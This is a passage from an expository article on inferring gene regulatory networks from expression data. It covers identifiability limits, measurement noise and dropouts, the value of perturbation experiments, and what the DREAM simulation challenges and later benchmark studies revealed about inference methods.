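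Some methods train neural networks on known regulatory links. SIRENE (2009), a forerunner that did not use a neural network, trained a separate classifier for each transcription factor to tell its known targets from other genes. This can work well for a factor with many known targets, but the classifier can't be trained for a factor with none. Recent methods train one large model on many factors at once. DeepIMAGER (2024) turns the joint expression pattern of two genes into something like an image and trains an image-recognition network to identify the pairs that binding experiments support.

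GRNFormer (2025), from Hegde and colleagues' own group, starts with a correlation network and cuts it into overlapping pieces of 100 genes around each transcription factor. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, converts each gene's expression into a list of numbers that also reflects the gene's neighbours. A second component turns these lists into a probability for every possible edge. Training adjusts the model to match links from binding experiments and from STRING, a database of protein associations. Two other 2025 methods differ mainly in how they define the task. AnomalGRN treats regulatory links as rare anomalies among all gene pairs, and GCLink learns to separate known links from randomly chosen pairs.

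These methods fill in the gaps of a partly known network, whereas older methods such as GENIE3 and ARACNE start from expression data alone. A trained model can do well by learning which transcription factors have many recorded targets, without learning much about how expression reflects regulation. Hegde and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.99 for AnomalGRN and 0.9 for GRNFormer, but they caution that the list is not a strict benchmark. Each figure comes from the method's own publication and a different dataset.

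SPREd does not need known biological links because it trains on simulated expression data, where the programmer knows every link. Its accuracy on real cells depends on how closely the simulator resembles them. Other groups instead extract networks from foundation models, large neural networks already trained on millions of single-cell profiles.

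## What expression data can and cannot determine in principle

Even unlimited data would correct only some of the mistakes that inference methods make, because different networks can produce exactly the same expression table. A network is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, it is the only network compatible with unlimited samples. Identifiability depends heavily on these assumptions, and cells violate most of them to some degree.

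### Two genes with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose that genes X and Y have Gaussian expression levels with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8. X could activate Y, so that Y = 0.8X + noise, or Y could activate X, so that X = 0.8Y + noise. Alternatively, neither gene may affect the other, and an unmeasured factor H could drive both, with X and Y each equal to about 0.89H plus separate noise. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its means, variances and correlations, which are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on the expression data can tell them apart.

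Stranger explanations fit the data equally well. The genes could activate each other (X = 0.5Y + noise and Y = 0.5X + noise). X could even repress Y if a hidden factor H activates both genes strongly enough to mask the repression (X = 0.9H + noise and Y = −0.2X + 1.11H + noise).

In samples where X happens to be 3, Y averages 2.4 under every one of these explanations. An experimenter who forces X to 3, overriding whatever normally controls it, gets different answers:

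| Explanation | Mean of Y when X is forced to 3 | Mean of X when Y is forced to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| X activates Y | 2.4 | 0 |
| Y activates X | 0 | 2.4 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y activate each other | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hidden common cause, and X represses Y | −0.6 | 0 |

Forcing X shows whether X acts on Y. If X doesn't act on Y, the experimenter must also force Y to find out whether Y acts on X or something else drives both. The masked repression in the last row may matter in practice, since Larsen and colleagues found that known repressors in *E. coli* correlate slightly positively with their targets on average.

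### Markov equivalence

With three or more genes, we can use conditional independence to rule out some networks from the table. Two genes are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third gene's level, knowing the level of one doesn't help us predict the other. In the chain A→B→C, A and C are independent given B, which is why their partial correlation was zero. But the same is true in the reversed chain C→B→A and in the fork A←B→C, where B regulates both A and C.

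Networks that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent, and those independences alone cannot distinguish them. *Inferring cellular networks* (Markowetz and Spang, 2007) describes this as a theoretical limit that even infinitely many samples cannot remove.

The collider A→B←C is different because, as in the earlier example of two regulators with a shared target, A and C are independent but become dependent when we hold B constant. Acyclic networks are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders in which the two regulators have no link between them. An algorithm working from independences can therefore, at best, find every link and the direction of some of them.

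*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts 25 acyclic networks on three variables, which fall into 11 equivalence classes of networks that imply the same independences. The feed-forward loop, in which A regulates B and both regulate C, belongs to the largest class, along with the five other ways of directing three links without a cycle. Every pair of genes in these networks is linked, so they imply no independences. Knowing that C is not a transcription factor would settle the direction of its links with A and B, but not the direction of the link between A and B.

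### Faithfulness, hidden causes and feedback

Even finding the equivalence class requires assuming faithfulness, which means that genes are independent only where the network structure implies it. Effects that cancel violate this assumption. Suppose A activates B with strength 0.8, B activates C with strength 0.5, and A also represses C directly with strength −0.4. The indirect effect of A on C is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which cancels the direct effect and leaves A and C uncorrelated.

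The PC algorithm, a standard method, deletes the link between two genes whenever they test as independent, either outright or given some set of other genes. Here it would delete the real link from A to C because the two happen to be independent. Since A and C become dependent given B (their partial correlation is −0.24), it would then classify B as a collider and draw an arrow from C to B, which reverses the true edge.

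With limited samples, near-cancellation can hide a dependence just as exact cancellation does. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has probability zero when link strengths vary continuously, does not address this problem. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) generated random networks of ten variables, with two neighbours per variable on average and link strengths between −1 and 1. In about 90% of these networks, at least one partial correlation that should have signalled a dependence was within 0.01 of zero. An experimenter would need roughly 38,000 samples for an even chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level.

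Ruling out weak links helped a great deal when the network was a tree, but hardly at all when there were many alternative routes between variables. The 90% figure concerns getting the whole network right, however, and one near-cancellation can leave most of the reconstruction intact. *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (2012) adds that the data cannot fully test whether faithfulness holds.

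The guarantee also requires the table to include every common cause. *Inference on the structure of gene regulatory networks* (Wang and Wang, 2021) describes how a mixture of cell types can break this requirement even when the table covers every gene. Suppose two genes are independent within each of two equally common cell types, but both average two standard deviations higher in one type than in the other. In the pooled cells they correlate at 0.5, because cell type is a hidden common cause. The number of cells in a sample can also be a hidden common cause. *A nitty-gritty aspect of correlation and network inference from gene expression data* (Klebanov and Yakovlev, 2008) points out that a microarray adds up signals from a random number of cells, which distorts the correlations between genes.

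Some algorithms allow for hidden causes, but their output is less specific, because a link between two genes may mean that one regulates the other, that something else drives both, or some combination of these.

Feedback makes a network even harder to infer. Eberhardt and colleagues note that two cyclic networks can imply the same independences even though they link different pairs of genes. The data may therefore not determine which genes are connected, let alone in which direction. Wang and Wang reasonably call the assumption of no cycles "truly unrealistic in biology".

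### How noise makes indirect links look direct

All of this assumes accurate measurements of each gene. In the earlier chain A→B→C, with both coefficients equal to 0.8, suppose the instrument measures A and C perfectly but adds noise of variance 0.5 to B. The measured level of B is still fairly good, with a correlation of 0.82 to the true level.

The variance of the reading is 1.5, so its correlation with A falls from 0.8 to 0.8/√1.5 = 0.65, and its correlation with C falls by the same amount. The correlation between A and C stays at 0.64. The partial correlation of A and C given the reading of B is then

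(0.64 − 0.65²) / (1 − 0.65²) ≈ 0.37

If B is measured without error, the partial correlation between A and C given B is zero in the chain A → B → C. The fork A ← B → C has the same correlations, and *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2017) derives the general formula for it when B is measured with noise. If each true correlation with B is ρ and the noise variance is γ² times the variance of B, the partial correlation is γ²ρ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²). As the noise grows, this approaches ρ², the ordinary correlation between A and C, so adjusting for the measured B has almost no effect.

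The false link's partial correlation of 0.37 is larger than that of the real direct link from A to C in the feed-forward loop, which was only 0.27. Within the noisy chain, the true link between B and C falls to 0.40, barely above the false one. More samples increase a method's confidence in the false link.

An experimenter who knows how noisy the reading is, perhaps from repeated measurements, can correct for the noise by subtracting 0.5 from the measured variance of B and recalculating. The correction is difficult when the noise variance is unknown or the error depends on the gene's true level.

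Dropouts in single-cell data are errors of that second kind. *Anchored Causal Inference in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2019) cites an estimate that false zeros occur with a probability of 24% to 76%, depending on the technology. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2024) shows that dropouts lead to inferred networks with too many links. Among cells where B reads zero, B is truly silent in some and quite active in others, so A and C remain associated across those cells.

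Filling in the missing values cannot work in general. A gene active in half of cells that drops out 60% of the time gives a positive reading in 20% of cells, and so does a gene active in 80% of cells that drops out 75% of the time. But Dai and colleagues also prove that the conditional independences can be recovered even though the true expression levels cannot. When testing whether A and C are independent given B, an analyst can discard the cells in which B reads zero.

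The proof assumes, among other things, that there are no hidden causes or cycles and that a gene's dropouts do not depend on any other gene. The method also discards a lot of data. If each gene independently reads zero in 80% of cells, a test that holds three genes constant can use only the 0.8% of cells in which all three are nonzero.

### More genes than samples

Identifiability concerns unlimited samples. When genes outnumber samples, methods such as the lasso rely on sparsity, the assumption that each gene has few regulators.

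Sparsity, meaning that each gene has few regulators, reduces the number of possible networks. With 300 candidate transcription factors, a target gene has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets of regulators. If it has exactly three regulators, about 4.5 million sets remain, and identifying the right one takes about 22 yes-or-no answers instead of 300.

It also makes extra genes cheap. In the theory that Uhler and colleagues draw on, the PC algorithm succeeds if every relevant partial correlation exceeds a threshold proportional to

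√(d × log p / n)

where *p* is the number of genes, *n* the number of samples and *d* the largest number of links that any gene has. Going from 300 genes to the 4,297 in the *E. coli* table raises this threshold by only about a fifth. But *d* counts a gene's targets as well as its regulators. If one transcription factor has 100 targets, the threshold is nearly six times what it would be if no gene had more than three links.

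The near-cancellations described above also become more common as networks grow. For trees with a limited number of links per gene, Uhler and colleagues conclude that the number of genes must grow more slowly than √(n / log n), where n is the number of samples, so doubling the genes requires more than four times as many samples. This limit applies to recovering the whole equivalence class with the PC algorithm when link strengths are spread evenly around zero. Producing a ranking whose top edges are mostly right takes far fewer samples. With so few samples, however, the data can't show that the network is sparse, because a dense network always fits at least as well.

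### What a snapshot of single cells leaves open

Single-cell tables ease the shortage of samples, because each of thousands of cells counts as one. But sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody sees what it would have done next. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, analysed what this leaves undetermined. They treat each cell as a point in a space with one dimension per gene, and keep account of the cells in each small region:

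∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc

Here *c* is the density of cells, *v* their average velocity through the space, and *R* the rate at which cells appear by dividing or arriving, minus the rate at which they die or leave. Gene regulation shapes *v*, but a snapshot shows only *c*, and many velocities give the same density.

A snapshot of cells spread along a line between two states could show cells moving in either direction, depending on which end they enter and which end they leave. Even the correct average velocity would not determine how individual cells behave, since a slow average drift could come from every cell moving slowly forward or from a large forward flow and a slightly smaller backward one. Cells that cycle steadily around a ring of states can have the same density as cells that wander around it at random, so oscillations are invisible in a snapshot. Cells with the same mRNA may also differ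 in some lasting way, such as how their DNA is packed, and so have different futures.

To get a single answer, Weinreb and colleagues assumed that a cell's measured state determines the probabilities of its future states and that there are no oscillations. They also had to supply estimates of *R* and of the randomness in cells' movements. On a simulated circuit of two genes that repress each other, the predicted cell fates correlated with the true ones at above 0.98. On a circuit whose cells oscillate before committing to a fate, the method could not predict the fates of the uncommitted cells. On 3,803 blood progenitor cells from mouse bone marrow, its predictions correlated with laboratory results at 0.91 after the team excluded one disputed cell population.

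However, good predictions of cell fate do not show that the inferred regulatory links are correct. Without oscillations, cells in this model move downhill on a fixed landscape, so the effect of gene *i* on gene *j* must equal the effect of *j* on *i*. The model therefore cannot represent any one-way regulation, including that of an ordinary target by a transcription factor. Weinreb and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that a realistic description of cell fates implies an entirely unrealistic picture of regulation. Klein later reported in *Lineage and state dynamics in stem cell differentiation* that tests using records of which cells share an ancestor showed both successes and failures of such methods, along with evidence of hidden variables.

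Conditional independence can also fail in snapshot data. Wang and Wang point out that if a chain from A to B to C operates over time, A and C may be dependent given B's current level, because C's level partly reflects B's earlier level. In a chain with linear effects of 0.8, where every mRNA decays at rate 1, the partial correlation of A and C given B is only −0.02 if random fluctuations of equal strength hit all three genes. If the fluctuations in B and C have a tenth of the variance of those in A, the partial correlation is −0.20, and a method would report that A represses C.

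Richer measurements recover some of the information that a single snapshot loses. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a class of random processes, snapshots at several times are enough to reconstruct the paths that cells take. *Inferring gene regulation dynamics from static snapshots of gene expression variability* shows that one snapshot can reveal some dynamics if a cell carries two fluorescent reporter proteins that mature at different speeds, because the two reflect activity over different past periods.

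### Finding direction without a perturbation

Time order is the most obvious clue to direction, because a cause comes before its effect. If a dataset contained closely spaced readings of the same cells, every arrow would run from an earlier reading to a later one. This would settle the directions and allow for feedback, as dynamic Bayesian networks do. The readings must be close together because if A has time to affect B and B has time to affect C between two readings, A will appear to act on C directly. Current sequencing cannot provide such data, because it measures each cell only once.

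Non-Gaussian noise can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose that X is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that Y = X + noise, where the noise has the same distribution. For any value of X, Y can vary over a range of width 2. But the range of X depends on Y. When Y is 0, X can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but when Y is close to 2, X must be close to 1. The errors in predicting Y from X are therefore unrelated to X, while the errors in predicting X from Y depend on Y, so X must be the cause. With linear effects and Gaussian noise, the errors are unrelated to the predictor in both directions. A curved relationship between cause and effect usually creates a similar asymmetry, even when the noise is Gaussian.

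Expression levels are often skewed, and many genes respond nonlinearly to their regulators, which seems to suit the method of inferring causal direction from prediction errors. But the method also needs accurate measurements and no hidden causes. Zhang and colleagues show that when the cause is measured with noise, the prediction errors depend on it even in the true direction, so the asymmetry between the two directions is no longer reliable.

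*Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012) describes a more specialised exception. If every gene's noise has the same variance, the effect in a two-gene network varies more than its cause, so comparing their variances shows the direction. There is little reason to expect equal noise in cells, and scaling every gene to unit variance, as GENIE3 does, would remove this difference anyway.

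Natural differences in DNA are more promising. A variant that raises the level of X is present before X is expressed, so it works like a small perturbation of X. The inference that X affects Y fails if the variant also affects Y other than through X.

### What perturbations restore

Forcing a gene's level disconnects it from its usual regulators. Any association that remains between that gene and others must come from its own effects, which rules out hidden common causes and reversed arrows, but those effects may be indirect. Forcing A to 3 moves the mean of C to 1.92 in the chain and to 2.1 in the feed-forward loop. To test whether A acts on C directly, the experimenter must also hold B at 0. The mean of C then stays at 0 in the chain but moves to 0.9 in the loop.

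Eberhardt and colleagues calculated how many experiments are needed to determine a whole network of *N* variables. In each experiment, the researcher sets some of the variables to independent random values and observes the rest. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If each can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough.

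Testing many pairs at once reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment reveals whether X acts on Y if it randomises X and leaves Y alone. If the genes are numbered in binary, the first experiment can randomise every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one of them. A final experiment with no randomisation shows which pairs are linked. If X and Y are linked but randomising X has no effect on Y, the arrow runs from Y to X.

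Eight genes would need four experiments instead of seven. For the 4,297 genes in the *E. coli* table, the number of experiments would fall from 4,296 to 13, or to about 1,140 with at most ten genes per experiment.

These figures assume no feedback, no hidden causes, and enough data in each experiment to reveal every independence perfectly. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that *N* single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(*N*) larger ones, would suffice when there are hidden causes.

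Wang and Wang compare how much of a network different kinds of expression data could determine with enough samples. They assume that the data cover all the genes in the network and that outside conditions stay constant.

| Data | Without perturbations | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells, one time | Part, given faithfulness and no cycles | All, under the same assumptions |
| Single cells, different ones at each time | Part, given faithfulness and no cycles | All, under the same assumptions |
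| Single cells, the same ones over time | All | All |
| Bulk samples, one time | None | All, if perturbing the genes on every route between two genes blocks the influence |
| Bulk samples, several times | None | All, if the same blocking condition holds or the system is linear |

The two entries of "None" are too pessimistic for most real collections. Wang and Wang assume that bulk samples average over so many cells that repeated measurements give the same result, leaving no variation to analyse. The samples in the *E. coli* table do vary, because different laboratories grew the bacteria under different conditions. Those conditions amount to perturbations whose direct targets are mostly unknown.

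Real perturbations are also cruder than the theory requires. The 13-experiment scheme would set roughly half of a bacterium's genes to random levels at once, and the cell would be unlikely to survive. Eberhardt and colleagues note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising it, and Wang and Wang add that no technique can hold a gene at a chosen level above zero.

Gene suppression is often incomplete. In one set of experiments that Wang and Wang cite, a common silencing method brought only about 70% of the targeted genes below 40% of their normal level, and about 10% became more active. If a partial knockdown of B leaves enough B working, A can still influence C through B, and the experimenter will mistake a chain for a feed-forward loop.

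## Tests on simulated gene networks

By the mid-2000s biologists had many inference methods but little idea which worked. Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* that the number of methods was doubling every two years. Most comparisons covered only a few methods, and the people making the comparisons had often developed one of them.

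In 2006 Gustavo Stolovitzky of IBM and others founded DREAM (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) to provide an impartial test. Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, say they borrowed the format from CASP, a contest in protein-structure prediction. In CASP, teams predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, which a laboratory has already determined by X-ray crystallography but not yet published. DREAM's teams likewise download data and submit predictions by a deadline, and the organisers score the predictions without knowing the teams' names or methods.

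CASP can get its answers from crystallography, but no comparable experiment reveals the full wiring of an unknown gene network. Contestants could recognise a well-studied network and look up its links. Biologists can build small circuits of known wiring into living cells, but few exist. DREAM's organisers therefore often used simulated networks, whose links they had set themselves.

### How GeneNetWeaver builds a test network

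The simulated networks in DREAM3 (2008), DREAM4 (2009) and DREAM5 (2010) came from one program, GeneNetWeaver, described by Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano (2011). It starts from the known regulatory maps of *E. coli* and yeast and extracts groups of genes that are more tightly connected than chance would predict. Some earlier simulators connected genes at random, which misses features of real networks such as modules and common three-gene patterns.

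The program then gives each gene two equations, one for its mRNA level *x* and one for its protein level *y*:

dx/dt = m × f − λx

dy/dt = r × x − μy

Here *m* is the gene's maximum rate of transcription, *r* the rate of translation, and λ and μ the rates at which mRNA and protein decay. The function *f* runs from 0 (gene off) to 1 (fully on) and depends on the protein levels of the gene's regulators. In the simplest case, a single activator with protein level *y* switches the gene fully on when bound and leaves it off otherwise, so *f* is the fraction of time it spends bound to the DNA:

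f = (y/k)ⁿ / [1 + (y/k)ⁿ]

The constant *k* is the protein level at which the site is occupied half the time, and *n* sets how sharply the gene responds. With *n* = 2, doubling the protein from *k* to 2*k* raises *f* from 50% to 80%. If a gene has several regulators, the program averages over every combination of bound and unbound sites. Some genes need two regulators together, while others respond to either one.

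To simulate a knockout, the program sets *m* to zero for one gene and lets the network settle. For a knockdown, it halves *m*. It can also change all genes slightly at once, as if each sample came from a different patient, or start the network from a random state and record how it recovers. Finally, it adds noise. In DREAM3 this was Gaussian measurement error, while DREAM4 added random fluctuations in transcription and translation and a noise model taken from microarrays.

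These networks are easier to infer than real ones in at least two ways. Once a simulated cell has settled, the second equation gives y = (r/μ)x, so each regulator's protein level is exactly proportional to its mRNA level. Teams received only mRNA levels, but in settled cells these could fully substitute for protein levels. No simulated regulator can behave like the lac repressor, whose activity changes while its mRNA stays flat. The simulated networks are also much denser. The 100-gene networks in DREAM3 had between 119 and 551 of 9,900 possible edges, or 1.2% to 5.6%, whereas the yeast reference described earlier has about 0.18%. One of the ten-gene networks had 25 of 90 possible edges, so random guessing would achieve a precision of 28%.

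Marbach and colleagues also list what the model leaves out, including regulation after transcription and the packing of DNA. Prill and colleagues report that none of the DREAM3 networks contained a feedback loop.

### What happened in DREAM3

Twenty-nine teams entered the network challenge. It had three parts, each with five networks, of 10, 50 and 100 genes respectively. For every network, the teams received the normal expression levels, the levels after knocking out and knocking down each gene in turn, and between 4 and 46 time series of 21 points each. Few laboratories have data this complete. The teams returned 390 ranked lists of directed edges, and the organisers calculated how likely a random list was to match each one's AUROC and AUPR.

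Eleven of the 29 teams did no better than chance on average, at a significance threshold of 0.01. Most methods had a precision below 50%. Marbach and colleagues note that well-known researchers in the field were spread across all the ranks, although some teams may have been inexperienced. Prill and colleagues count failures separately for each network size, using AUROC alone, and find that 26 of 29 teams did no better than chance on ten genes, 14 of 27 on fifty and 8 of 22 on a hundred. The ten-gene results look worst partly because a network that small has only 90 possible edges, which makes it hard for a method to score significantly better than chance.

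The type of method hardly affected how well a team did. Correlation, mutual information, Bayesian networks and fitted equations all appeared among both the top five teams and the teams that failed.

Kevin Yip and colleagues at Yale won all three parts. They had built several models, including some based on differential equations, but most of their score came from a simple analysis of the knockouts. It predicted an edge from A to B if deleting A changed the level of B by more than noise would explain.

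In their supplement, Marbach and colleagues checked this with an even simpler rule. For each gene they took the mean and standard deviation of its level across the knockout experiments, and scored the edge from A to B by

z = (level of B when A is deleted − mean level of B) / standard deviation of B

Suppose that B is near 0.8 in 99 strains, with a noise of 0.05, and falls to 0.2 in the strain without A. The edge from A then gets a *z* of about −7.6, while deleting an unrelated gene typically gives a score between −1 and 1. Ranking edges by the absolute value of *z* would have come second on the ten-gene networks, first on the fifty-gene ones and joint first on the hundred-gene ones. This simple calculation on knockout data thus did about as well as the best methods available, which fits the theory that perturbations reveal the direction of an edge and ordinary variation often does not.

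The scores also didn't show where in each list the errors fell, which matters to anyone planning experiments. On one 100-gene network, the winner's first few predictions were wrong, but its precision then rose to about 0.7 and stayed there far down the list. The second-placed team's first few predictions were all correct, but its precision then fell sharply. A laboratory that tested only the top few predictions from each list would have misjudged both predicted networks. Prill and colleagues therefore argue that validating only a method's top ten predictions, as is common, reveals little about the rest of its network.

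### Three errors on three genes

Marbach and colleagues looked at how each method handled small patterns within the larger networks. Three kinds of mistake kept recurring.

A **fan-out error** occurs when gene A regulates both B and C, and a method mistakes their co-expression for an edge between them. Knockouts protect against this error because deleting B leaves C's expression unchanged.

Suppose A regulates B and B regulates C, as in the earlier chain. Deleting A also changes C, so a method that relies on knockout data wrongly predicts a direct link from A to C, which is called a cascade error. The winning team made this error more often than other teams because its rule treated every change as a direct effect.

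In a fan-in error, genes A and B both regulate C, and a method gives each of these edges less confidence than it would give the edge from a sole regulator. If either A or B is enough to switch C on, deleting A does almost nothing because B keeps C active. Even when B can't fully compensate for the loss of A, it can mask part of A's effect.

The fan-in error was the most damaging for most of the leading methods. On the 100-gene networks, the fourth-placed method ranked edges to genes with a single regulator a median of 97% of the way up its list. For genes with nine regulators, the median was 46%, slightly worse than random. Only the winning method largely avoided this error. Marbach and colleagues suggest that this was because it made no assumption about how regulators combine, whereas many other methods assumed a simple form, often a weighted sum.

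Many teams predicted some of the same false edges. In one of the 100-gene networks, Prill and colleagues identified the 98 most commonly predicted false edges. Fifty-one of them were shortcuts or links between genes with a shared regulator. Among the other 9,677 gene pairs with no true edge, only 920 were of these kinds. So about half of these shared errors came from confusing direct with indirect relationships.

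Because the methods made different errors, averaging their rankings worked well. Combining the top five teams' rankings would have beaten the winner on the ten-gene and fifty-gene networks. Even the average of all the teams' rankings would have placed second or third in every part, although a third of the teams did no better than guessing.

### How far a ranking depends on the simulator

Teams that had done well on the fifty-gene networks of DREAM2 did not do well on those of DREAM3. Different people had generated the data. The DREAM2 networks had loops but no measurement noise, while the DREAM3 networks had noise but no loops. Prill and colleagues conclude that DREAM identifies the best teams for a given dataset, and that no algorithm is best for all datasets.

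DREAM4 supports this. Schaffter and colleagues ran Yip's method on its 100-gene networks and found that it would have come seventh. This was partly because the method assumed Gaussian noise, which was exactly right for DREAM3 but wrong for DREAM4. The winning method, from a team led by Pinna, computed *z*-scores and then tried to remove shortcuts in cascades. Schaffter and colleagues found no significant difference between its results and those of plain *z*-scores, probably because indirect effects in these simulations are nearly always weaker than direct ones and so rank lower anyway.

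They then compared six methods on new networks of their own. ARACNE, CLR and GENIE3 tended to make fan-out errors, while the three knockout methods made cascade errors. Yeast's gene network contains more cascades than that of *E. coli*, and the knockout methods did significantly worse on networks taken from yeast. Adding up to 400 more samples in which all genes varied slightly did not consistently improve the results of ARACNE, CLR and GENIE3. This would be expected if these methods need a different kind of data, not just more data.

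A method's score on simulated data may not be an upper limit on how well it can do in a cell. Marbach and colleagues think methods that fail on simulated networks would probably do even worse on real ones, because real data are scarcer and real regulation departs further from what the methods assume. That is plausible for most methods, but Prill and colleagues report a possible exception. They ran a well-respected algorithm, which they don't name, on the DREAM3 data, and its predictions were no better than chance. The algorithm needed regulators and targets to vary together across many conditions, and the simulated data contained almost no such variation. Some real datasets do contain it, so a poor score in DREAM3 can mean that the simulated experiments did not suit the method.

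### Predicting measurements without finding the wiring

After DREAM2, some participants objected to scoring networks at all. They argued that researchers should predict only what they can measure. A network is itself a model of the cell, and if nobody knows the true network, scoring predictions against one may do more harm than good.

The organisers accepted much of this. DREAM3 included new challenges in which teams predicted withheld measurements, such as the activity of 50 yeast genes in a mutant strain. The organisers also kept the network challenge, arguing that someone had to check the methods because biologists were still publishing inferred networks and funders were still paying for them. Simulation made the test somewhat less realistic, but it allowed predictions to be compared with a network whose true structure was known.

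Good predictions don't guarantee a good network, though. In a DREAM3 challenge on how liver cells respond to drugs and signals, the two best teams used purely statistical methods, without any signalling network. Their predictions were accurate, but the organisers learned almost nothing about the biology from them.

A later pair of challenges tested the two abilities separately. Meyer, Cokelaer and colleagues (2014), in *Network topology and parameter estimation*, gave teams a budget of credits to buy simulated experiments. Deleting a gene cost 800 credits, and knocking one down cost 350. Following two proteins over time by fluorescence cost 400, and precisely measuring how one regulator binds its target cost 1,600. Teams could buy some data, analyse it and then decide what to buy next.

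In the first challenge, the teams received the complete wiring of a nine-gene network. They had to estimate its 45 unknown parameters and predict how three proteins would change over time after a perturbation. Most of the 12 teams' predictions came close. The probability of the winner's protein predictions arising by chance was about 10⁻²⁵.

Teams could predict protein levels accurately without estimating the parameters accurately. The team with the second-best protein predictions had the second-worst parameter estimates, which were no closer to the true values than random ones. Many combinations of parameters produce the same behaviour, and this team had concentrated on getting the combinations right. Another team had one of the three most accurate sets of parameter estimates but came last in predicting protein levels.

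In the second challenge, the teams received an eleven-gene network and had to find its three missing links. No team found more than one. The winner's score had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, which is weak evidence of skill because it was the best of 12 entries. Most teams, including the winner, chose candidate links by inspecting the data and using their judgement.

The winning team later worked out why it had missed one link. The regulator's protein level was far above *k* in almost every experiment teams could buy. If a protein is at ten times *k* and *n* is 1, its binding site is occupied 91% of the time, and doubling the protein only raises this to 95%. The target barely responds, so the data contain almost no evidence of the link.

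The two challenges don't provide a controlled comparison, because the networks, the available measurements and the scoring all differed. Still, finding three links in an eleven-gene network is a far smaller problem than reconstructing a bacterium's network. The teams mostly failed at it, even though they knew the other links and the form of the equations and could choose their own perturbations.

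### Seven difficulties, one at a time

Contests like these show that a method failed but seldom why. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) designed a simulation to explain why methods built to recover causes often do no better than plain correlation on real single-cell data.

Their standard network has 25 genes, 800 cells and no loops. Each gene's level is a weighted sum of its regulators' levels plus Gaussian noise, with weights between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value. They varied seven difficulties one at a time, each at five levels: dropout, hidden causes, a mixture of cell types, feedback, the density of links, the number of cells, and gradual change in the strength of regulation. With repeats, a nonlinear version and some combinations of difficulties, there were 6,120 runs.

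The tests compared six methods. Correlation, mutual information, GENIE3 and the PC algorithm appeared in earlier sections. GES (greedy equivalence search) normally adds and removes links to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. NOTEARS fits the weights of all possible links at once. It minimises the total squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and allows only networks without loops.

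The table gives AUPR. The first three columns of scores are for detecting whether two genes are linked, regardless of direction, and random guessing would score about 0.1 in them. The values for dropout and hidden causes are approximate because they combine the clean scores with the reported drops.

| Method | Clean data | 80% dropout | 16 hidden causes | Clean data, with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
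| Correlation | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| GENIE3 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| PC | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GES | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| NOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The three causal methods (PC, GES and NOTEARS) performed best on clean data but lost their lead under heavy dropout. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues at one point describe correlation as the best method under heavy dropout, but its margin over NOTEARS was smaller than the standard error, so the two were effectively tied. The performance of mutual information and GENIE3 fell sharply. Mutual information sorts each gene's readings into six equally filled bins, which is hardly possible when four-fifths of the readings are zero, and GENIE3's trees have little left to split.

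The simulated dropout distorts readings differently from real dropout. In the study's equations, expression levels centre on zero and about half are negative, so setting a low reading to zero moves it to the middle of the range and makes a nearly silent gene look moderately active. In a real cell, zero is the lowest possible reading, so a weakly active gene that drops out looks silent. The losses in the table may therefore differ in size from those on real data.

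Hidden causes lowered every method's score, as the theory predicts. With 16 hidden causes, each affecting about 30% of the genes, all six methods scored between 0.59 and 0.70, and NOTEARS's score fell the most.

The study also reports that combined difficulties do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. For some methods this was almost inevitable. Mutual information started at 0.95, and its three separate losses add up to 1.60, which exceeds its starting score.

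### Variance as a clue to direction

The last column of the table looks suspicious. NOTEARS scored 0.99 with direction included, but with Gaussian noise and linear effects, the correlations alone can't determine the direction of every edge, so NOTEARS must have used other information.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, identified one such clue in many simulated benchmarks. Variance tends to grow from causes to effects, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. They measured the share of causal paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. The share averaged above 94% in their simulations, which copied common settings. On a real dataset of signalling proteins it was 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

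An example with two genes, A and B, shows how NOTEARS benefits. If B = 0.75A + noise, and A and the noise both have variance 1, then B has variance 1.56. With an arrow from A to B, the total squared error is 1 for A plus 1 for the unexplained part of B, or 2. With an arrow from B to A, it is 1.56 for B plus 0.64 for the unexplained part of A, or 2.20. NOTEARS picks the direction with the smaller error, which here is the correct one.

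Halving the unit in which A is recorded doubles its values and raises its variance to 4. The errors are then 5 for A→B and 4.12 for B→A, so the method reverses the arrow even though the genes have not changed. If both genes are standardised to variance 1, both errors are 1.64 and no longer indicate a direction.

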